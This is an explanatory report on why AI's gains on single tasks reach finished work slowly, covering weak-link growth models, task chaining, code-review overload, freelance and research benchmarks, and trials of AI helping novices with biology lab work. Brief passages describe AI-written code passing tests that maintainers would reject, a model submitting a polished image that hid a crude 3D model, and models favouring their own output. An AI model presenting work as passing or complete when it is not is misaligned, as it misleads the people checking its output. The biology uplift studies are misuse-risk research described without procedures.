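This result depends heavily on $\sigma$. For the same third of GDP, the gain is 50% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and well over 200% at 0.75. Jones and Tonetti base their choice partly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits, since firms can also change which tasks they automate. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. We would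 expect this if extra computing couldn't make up for a shortage of other things. This is reasonable evidence about past machines, but we can infer little from it about how soon AI will take over the tasks that computers couldn't do.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. By that estimate, most growth came from moving machines into new tasks. The estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved each year falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

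*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the two groups' very different growth forecasts largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Forecasts also depend on when automation is expected to come. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects it earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, far above any of their scenarios.

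### When the last bottleneck goes

Relieving bottlenecks one by one can have a sudden effect even if the work on each is steady. Suppose that a task has five equally limiting steps and AI improves a different one each year. In the first case, each step takes 20 days and the improvement makes it 100 times as fast. In the second, each step handles 10 items a week and the improvement gives it 100 times the capacity. In the third, each step works half of the time and the improvement makes it certain to work.

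| Steps improved | Speed when times add | Pipeline output per week | Chance that all steps work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 3% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 10 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 10 | 13% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 10 | 25% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |

Anyone who watched only the pipeline's output would see four years without progress and then a hundredfold jump. Forecasters can detect the progress earlier by measuring each step's capacity. When the steps' chances of success multiply, the output gives more warning because every improvement doubles the overall chance of success, though half of the total gain still comes with the last improvement.

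Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the whole economy show a similar pattern. If AI continues the historical pace of automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines start to improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. Real income can't be infinite, so this result is best read as growth too fast for the model to describe. It occurs only once the last weak links are gone. If 5% of tasks always need people, infinite productivity in the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

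In the slower scenario, the path that ends in an explosion and the path that ends in stagnation look the same for about 75 years, so a forecaster couldn't tell from growth figures in those years whether the last tasks will ever be automated.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that AI will automate the bottlenecks that matter for growth. The paper calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. Energy, logistics and science are plausible examples. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary because growth can continue even if the amount of it stays fixed.

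The argument rests on two premises, that AI can do any kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Suppose that people kept one bottleneck entirely to themselves. AI would produce more and more of everything else, while the people's work stayed roughly fixed and became ever more valuable. At some point it would pay to move computing power to that work, however inefficient the AI was at it. If all work is a bottleneck, output then becomes

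$$Y = A\,(Q + H),$$

where $Q$ is total computing power, $H$ is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and $A$ is a constant. People's work now adds to output instead of multiplying it, so a shortage of people no longer limits growth.

This result describes the long run and gives no dates. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, keeps most of the model but allows physical work to need far more computing power than cognitive work. In one example, AI can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work only after 92. If some essential physical task is impossible to automate, people keep a share of income permanently. Bara's figures are too rough for the 80-year gap to be taken as a forecast. Bara assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power and that computing power grows by 22% a year. If it doubled every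 year, the gap would be about 23 years.

### Reorganising the work

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but people can sometimes drop a step or find a substitute for it. A developer who can't wait ten days for Apple could publish the app as a web page. Jones and Tonetti allow for substitutes within each task. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have done it by hand, with an ox and with a tractor. A bottleneck argument therefore depends on the claim that a step is necessary and that nobody has another way of doing it.

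People can also spend the time AI saves on the remaining steps. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study this for work in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. Their model builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 model, named after the O-ring, the faulty seal that led to the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, trace the same multiplication to William Shockley's 1957 paper on why some researchers produce far more than others.

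In a simple example, a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the whole is the product of the four qualities. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three, and the value of the whole rises to $(4/3)^3$, or about 2.4, times its original level. The machine would be worth using even if its quality were somewhat less than half the worker's.

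*The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans, 2026) describes a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and spends the time on strategy instead. Automating other work improves the bottleneck, legal judgment. This can't happen under Amdahl's law. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up its tasks one by one, will overstate how many workers AI displaces. But the benefit depends on extra time continuing to improve the work. A lawyer who already has enough time for strategy gains little from more, and if clients don't want more or better legal work, firms may employ fewer lawyers.

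Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, look at the order of the steps. In their model, a worker can do a step by hand or give it to AI and check the result, repeating until the AI gets it right. If instructing and checking takes time $t$ and the AI succeeds with probability $q$, the step takes $t/q$ of the worker's time on average. A run of neighbouring steps needs only one check, at the end, so a chain of $k$ steps takes

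$$\frac{t_k}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_k},$$

where $t_k$ is the time needed to check the last step.

They give an example with three steps, whose times can be read as minutes:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check AI | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately to whichever method is quicker, a person does the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Giving all three to AI as one chain takes 15.6 minutes. The AI then does a step that it fails 70% of the time, because stopping for a person to do that step would mean spending 25 minutes on the step before it.

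The chain needs about four attempts on average, so the time saved depends on each new attempt being as likely to succeed as the first. Repeated runs of METR's tasks suggest that an agent that has failed once will often fail again. The final check must also catch mistakes from the earlier steps, and the model assumes that checking a chain takes no longer than checking a single step. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining would still save time if longer chains took somewhat longer to check.

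Chaining can make a gradual improvement in AI look abrupt. Applying the formula to ten identical steps, each of which takes eight minutes by hand or six minutes to instruct and check, gives the following results:

| AI's chance of success on each step | Quickest arrangement | Worker's time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | All by hand | 80 minutes |
| 60% | All by hand | 80 minutes |
| 70% | Four chains of two or three steps | 59 minutes |
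| 80% | Two chains of five steps | 37 minutes |
| 90% | One chain of ten steps | 17 minutes |
| 99% | One chain of ten steps | 7 minutes |

Improving from 50% to 60% saves no work, while improving from 60% to 90% removes almost four-fifths of it. That gain comes partly from the AI and partly from removing the checks between steps. A firm that kept all ten checks would still need more than an hour at 90%.

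The order of steps also affects how much AI helps. In another of the paper's examples, a task has two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. If they alternate, the quickest plan uses no AI. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI does both, and the total time falls from 28 to about 24 minutes. Two jobs with the same share of easy steps may therefore gain different amounts from the same model.

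Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on how people use Anthropic's models. The steps that people give to AI tend to be next to each other, and people are more likely to give AI a given step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. People also use AI less for tasks in which the steps suited to AI are scattered. These findings are correlations, and a language model supplied the order of the steps for most occupations. However, the results also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order.

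### Using AI on the bottleneck itself

The most direct way to deal with a bottleneck is to improve it. Making only the 60-day step ten times as fast would cut the 100-day project to 46 days, while speeding up the other four steps equally would cut it to 64. Developers also have the strongest reason to work on the step that limits the rest. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, describe a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

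For much office work, the limiting step may soon be the people who direct and check the AI. Liang divides their effort into specifying what they want, checking the output, correcting errors and splitting the work into pieces. In Liang's model, a better agent lowers the effort per unit of work, but each kind of effort still grows in proportion to the size of the project. The total stops growing with the project only when all four kinds fall to zero per unit. Liang admits that the proportional growth is an assumption, and that the sharp change when all four reach zero is the prediction most likely to be wrong. For example, an agent that learned what its user wanted during a project would need fewer and fewer instructions.

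Checking is harder to hand over to AI than other work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to verify results will limit the economy once AI can carry out most tasks cheaply. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may have the same blind spots. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors let only 1% through if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors. The warning applies less to work that ordinary software can test, such as a mathematical proof written for a proof checker. For other work, firms may be tempted to remove the bottleneck by not checking. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push them towards this, with the costs of hidden errors falling partly on others.

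Bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI more than they prevent its harms. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links may bring the risks of AI sooner, because damage to one link can do great harm when everything else depends on it. Large economic gains require AI to take over nearly all of the weak links, whereas someone who wants to disrupt the financial system might need to break only one. But that person must also complete a series of steps, which has its own bottlenecks.

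## How much of AI's gain on single tasks reaches finished work?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026). Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast, in line with the top figure, and nothing else about a release changed. By Amdahl's law, releases would rise 30% if coding had taken a little over a third of the total time. That share is plausible, so slow steps elsewhere could explain the whole gap. But some of the extra activity may also be code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that was never going to be released.

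A randomised trial found a similar gap in research. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to its agent Claude Code. Over six months, these 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

The missing papers may still come, since six months is a short time to turn a new project into a paper. The trial also compared two groups that both used AI. 42% of the group with free access used it for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. A bigger difference in use might have had a bigger effect.

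### More code than people can review

A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target in the tenth month.

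| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical change grew larger, so developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. How much of the doubling AI caused is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of 14% and 18%. These estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect, though they probably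 understate a gain that grows with use.

The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. By these figures, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many changes as before but commented on only about 1.7 times as many. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments.

In a strict pipeline, reviewers would have limited the company's output. The company avoided this by having software do much of the checking and people do less per change. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but the measure misses unnoticed faults and code that has become harder to maintain. With lighter review, such faults could also take longer to find.

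Reviewers elsewhere are commenting less too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. The fall is nearly as large where there is no sign of AI, so either reviewers are short of time for all changes or a lot of AI-written code goes undetected.

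Close review still matters, because a lot of poor work passes automatic tests. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

### Whole projects and research tasks

The Remote Labor Index measures finished work more directly. It has 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI submission with the work a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

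When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's "A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation". Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort.

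The rate therefore doubled about four times in 13 months. Some of the gain came from a better set-up. For the Fable 5 test, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. The budget was $150 per project, a quarter of what the freelancers were paid on average. The rate can't keep doubling much longer, because one more doubling would bring it above 80%, and the remaining projects may be hard for different reasons.

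A client who hands over a hundred such projects will get about 41 acceptable ones back, but must still find out which ones they are. An AI can't yet do this checking reliably. The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where it agreed with human evaluators overall. But the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, and agents are worst at this kind of computer work.

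The index also comes with tidy briefs and all the input files. In Epoch AI's November 2026 test on its own staff's work, Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against the standard for employees and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, however, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poor candidates for reviewing their own drafts.

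OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

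An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), covers longer tasks. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 days for every day a person worked. If agents' work and people's work counted equally, the research organisation would have been doing four times the work of its staff alone. OpenAI expects progress to lag well behind such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time, and experiments need computing power as well as labour.

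To measure how much AI speeds people up, researchers would ideally compare them with people who work without it, but this has become difficult. METR's early-2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and METR began a second trial that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged the second trial's data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who still took part probably had less to gain from the tools, so the trial would understate the benefit.

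METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing two models. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

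That is a large gain for four months of progress, but it comes from a pilot on a single task, where timing shows immediately whether a change has helped. If a researcher spends a quarter of the week on similar work, the same speed-up saves only about a ninth of the week.

Other estimates cover all of a person's work instead of one task. In a METR survey of 349 technical staff, the median worker said that AI had raised the value of their work 1.4- to 2-fold. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this gain, and another METR note explains how such estimates can mislead. Suppose an analyst used to make two charts a week and now makes twenty because AI makes them easy. Making twenty by hand would have taken far longer, so the measured speed-up is very large, but the extra eighteen charts may be worth very little. Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar reasoning to Anthropic, whose contributors merge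 eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

### Why people still do hour-long work

Soon after METR published its time-horizon paper in March 2025, Epoch AI asked why people still did so much hour-long work when the best models could already complete hour-long tasks half the time. Most emails, for instance, take much less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write their own.

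A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. An analysis based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Yet on a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds, the best AI system in early 2025 got a little over 40% right, compared with about 73% for people. Later results from the Remote Labor Index support this point, since models do about as well on its long projects as on its short ones. Current models can finish in minutes coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

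Reliability is another obstacle, since time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) shrink quickly as the required success rate rises above 50%. Epoch AI admits that nobody knows what rate is needed in general, and that people also fail at long tasks. This weakens the case that reliability is an obstacle in work where mistakes are easy to spot.

The remaining reason is that most tasks depend on other tasks and on things only the worker knows. An AI can write a polite reply to a job enquiry, but it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job, when they are free or what the two people discussed last week. Access to a calendar would show when the recipient is free. Getting the rest might require recording people's conversations, which raises questions of privacy and custom that improving the model wouldn't resolve. For the same reason, an AI that could do every one-second task could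 not run the economy, even though all work can be divided into one-second pieces. Somebody would still have to divide the work and provide the information about other pieces that each one required.

The software company's records fit this account. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that He and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. Old code contains many decisions that nobody wrote down, but age may not be the whole reason for the gap, because the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

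### Does the world impose a speed limit?

If agents have to learn such things on the job, progress in practical work might stay slow no matter how fast test scores rise. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025.

Narayanan's main argument is that agents must learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations doing real tasks. Those cases take time to turn up, and few people volunteer to test agents when mistakes could be serious. This would explain why tools that write research summaries became useful before agents that shop, since a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a wrong purchase costs money. Narayanan also noted that when GPT-4 was released, people expected working agents almost immediately, but about half a dozen separate barriers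 then appeared, including unreliability, missing context and cost.

Cotra replied that developers may not have to train models for each job separately. Models might learn general skills from games, code and simulations, where practice is cheap. The most important of these skills would be noticing their own mistakes and learning new tasks from few examples. Ten million rounds of practice on video games might then reduce the number of real examples needed to learn a lawyer's job from ten million to 10,000. On this view, reliability could improve in many fields at once when those skills reach human level, without years of training in each field.

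They also disagreed about which users matter. Narayanan expects the effects on the wider world to spread gradually over decades. Cotra thinks this describes the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and law firms, and worries more about where the first drastic effects will occur. AI companies might apply their models mainly to AI research, so outsiders would see little until the models are far more capable.

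Cotra asked about an agent that could reliably do something like plan a wedding, but only by triple-checking everything at great expense. Narayanan said that this would be "super convincing" and that nothing so far suggested extra computing power alone could make agents reliable. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index does a version of this triple-checking, and the Center for AI Safety found that it improved results and let agents make good use of a larger budget. Agents still fail on most projects, so they aren't reliable, but a sixteenfold rise in their success rate in 13 months is hard to reconcile with a tight speed limit on self-contained work. Cotra's mechanism may not be the cause of the rise, because developers also had many real users to learn from in those months.

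Narayanan also said it would be strong evidence if AI companies began to defer to their own systems on broad decisions, such as leading teams or moving large sums of money. OpenAI's reports are close to the disclosure that he and Cotra wanted. They show agents working more hours than people, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents wrote in August, and people set the research priorities. So the companies have given agents a lot of work but much less authority. Outside the companies, the 30% rise in software releases looks more like Narayanan's gradual change than Cotra's sudden one.

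### Judgement, context and waiting for results

AI's ability to carry out well-specified tasks is the limit that has eased fastest. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose even faster. Human review became less of a limit in less than a year at the company that He and colleagues studied, but largely because the company reduced human checking. It may have to restore some of that checking if hidden faults build up.

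AI's judgement has improved unevenly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also cite broader analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline, so the limit on choosing questions may be weaker in some fields than in theirs. In AI research itself, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks that a computer can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

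Scientists still divide the work in much the same way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise.

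The pace is hardest to judge for context, because nobody regularly measures how much an agent knows about its workplace. Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought that AI couldn't automate most intellectual work until models can keep learning after release, and today's systems have no natural way to do this. A developer who found one might remove the limit in many workplaces at once. Until then, each organisation has to write down what its staff know or keep people available to tell the AI.

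AI has probably done least to speed up feedback from the physical world. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They said they spent most of that time on more research, and now have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of AI output to check. Self-reports of time savings have been wrong before, but a backlog is easier to notice than a change in one's own speed. Peter Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is not helping as much at the laboratory bench. A laboratory with twice as many ideas but the same equipment can't run more experiments, so it gains only if AI also helps it choose better experiments or waste fewer.

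## Does AI help novices complete a chain of laboratory tasks?

The scientists in those surveys already knew how to run an experiment. Much of the worry about misuse is about whether AI could guide people who don't through work that normally requires years of training. The best evidence comes from a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices, about half of them with AI, spent eight weeks on a chain of biology tasks.

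### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group, and the laboratory work then ran for 39 four-hour sessions.

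The participants received safety training but no other laboratory training. They had goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the steps, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Three core tasks used low-risk materials to stand in for the laboratory stages of building a virus. Participants had to grow cells and complete an assembly task and a production task. The main measure was how many people succeeded at all three. The study also included a warm-up task and a measurement task.

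| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people finished the core tasks with the internet alone, and four finished them with AI. According to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, forecasters had expected 12% to finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI. METR also reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

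The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance, with a gap in AI's favour that would arise by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because the steps follow one another. A group that gets more people through an early step will tend to stay ahead at later ones even if AI gives no further help.

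### What nine completions can show

So few people finished that the ratio between the two groups' success rates is very uncertain. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 13%. Five of the 76 without AI succeeded, which is compatible with about 2% to 15%. The best estimate is that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people had finished with AI and one fewer without it, the rates would have been 7.8% and 5.3%, and AI would have seemed to raise the chance of finishing by almost half.

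Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would finish without AI and 40% with it. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished, and at that rate a trial of this size had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

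So the lack of a measured effect is weak evidence against a doubling but strong evidence against very large effects. If AI had made novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. Still, it is probably the best single summary of how much mid-2025 models helped.

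A gain of 1.42 at each of three successive stages would multiply to a nearly threefold gain overall, but the same model estimates only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an upper limit of 2.35. One reason is that participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt production, so the production figures already include any help that AI gave with the cells.

Ability also varies between people, so those who managed one difficult task were more likely to manage another. Multiplying the three core success rates in the table gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group, or about one finisher in the first and one or two in the second. In fact, five people finished in the internet group and four in the AI group. About nine people in the internet group succeeded at production, and five of them also succeeded at assembly. In the AI group, about 14 succeeded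 at production, but only four of them also succeeded at assembly. AI may have helped some weaker participants with production but not with assembly, though with numbers this small the difference could easily be luck.

Neither group's completion rate estimates what a novice could do outside the trial. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the stages into one project, which made the work easier. But they had only 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. METR says it is still unclear whether trials like this overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

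Other laboratory evidence is more limited. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work attempted a three-day procedure. Three of the five who had access to an OpenAI model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

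The pilot is more useful for showing where people failed. Nine of the ten got through the first day, but only four of those nine got through the second, and all four then finished. A later trial could focus on the second day. Romero-Severson and colleagues also found that AI's advice doesn't always fit real equipment. In early tests, a model that could process images and sound often gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

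### Much larger gains on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far bigger effect in work done entirely on a computer. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The 4.16 is an odds ratio. The success rate rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. If we treat the 5% as exact, the interval for this ratio of success rates runs from roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The upper limit for a typical task in the laboratory trial was 2.62, so the two ranges overlap slightly. The estimated effects are still quite different, but contrasting "four times as accurate" with "no significant difference" exaggerates the gap.

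With AI, the novices beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not using all the help available to them. On one test, for example, a model scored 61% alone, while novices with AI scored 42%.

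The UK government's AI Security Institute found an effect of similar size for written plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan. The institute adds that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but it gives no success rates, so the report can't settle whether the help with planning carries over to laboratory work.

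Several reasons could explain why AI helped so much on screen and so little in the trial. The most obvious is that a good answer is only one part of a laboratory task. On one of the eight problem sets, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the scientific paper that contained the key information. AI then made no clear difference, as people with it scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers think that supplying the paper removed most of AI's benefit. AI helps a lot when finding information is the bottleneck, but much less once people have the information and must use it.

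Given enough time, the gap between novices with and without AI also narrows. Suppose that a novice solves a problem on 5% of tries without AI and 17% with it, and can tell each time whether the attempt worked. After 12 independent tries, the chances of success are 46% without AI and 89% with it. After 40 tries, they are 87% and nearly 100%. Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so part of AI's benefit may have been saving time. That fits the cell-growing task, where people with AI succeeded earlier, but it doesn't explain the assembly task, which most people in both groups never completed.

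Mistakes also do more damage in a chain of tasks than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. In a laboratory, someone who feels certain carries on, and everything after the mistake may be wasted. When people in the computer-based study said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

Existing tests may be too tidy, because they tend to use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) instead introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, and a novice may not know whether an experiment has failed or the image is just ambiguous.

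### Finding the step that failed

Assembly was the only task on which the AI group did worse, and just 12 of its 77 members completed it. Before starting work at the bench, they had to choose inputs from a supplied collection and pick a suitable method. They could do this on a computer, so AI should have been especially useful.

In the trial's original coding, 56 of the 60 people who requested any materials requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 then succeeded. This made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

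In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this for the research groups SecureBio and RAND by reading the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. Many participants had requested several inputs at once, and the original coding counted a request as correct if it included the right ones. The notebooks showed which inputs they used. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants used a wrong combination and four more had the right inputs but the wrong method, which left 29 whose plan could have worked.

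| Step | Original coding | Re-coding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 of 77 (78%) | 60 of 77 (78%) |
| Used the right inputs | 56 of 60 (93%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Used the right method | Not separated | 29 of 33 (88%) |
| Completed the hands-on work | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The percentages in each column multiply to the same overall success rate, 16%, so nobody could have found the error from the final result. If researchers miss a failure at one step of a chain, they count it as a failure at the next step they measure. Here, people who had chosen the wrong inputs appeared unable to do the practical work.

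The correction increases how much a better model might achieve. Under the original coding, if everyone who requested materials had chosen perfectly, 60 people would have had a workable plan instead of 56, a gain of 7%. After re-coding, the number would rise from 29 to 60, slightly more than double. The most that perfect practical skill could multiply the number of people who succeeded falls from 4.7 times to 2.4 times. Practical work was still the step at which the largest share of people failed, but the share who failed at planning was now almost as large.

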